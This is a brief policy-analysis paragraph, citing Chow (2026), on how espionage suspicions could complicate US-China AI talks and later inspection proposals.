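Suspicion of espionage could affect US-China talks on AI long before anyone proposes resident inspectors. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the dialogue partly for what it could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who oppose inspections could quote them to support that suspicion.
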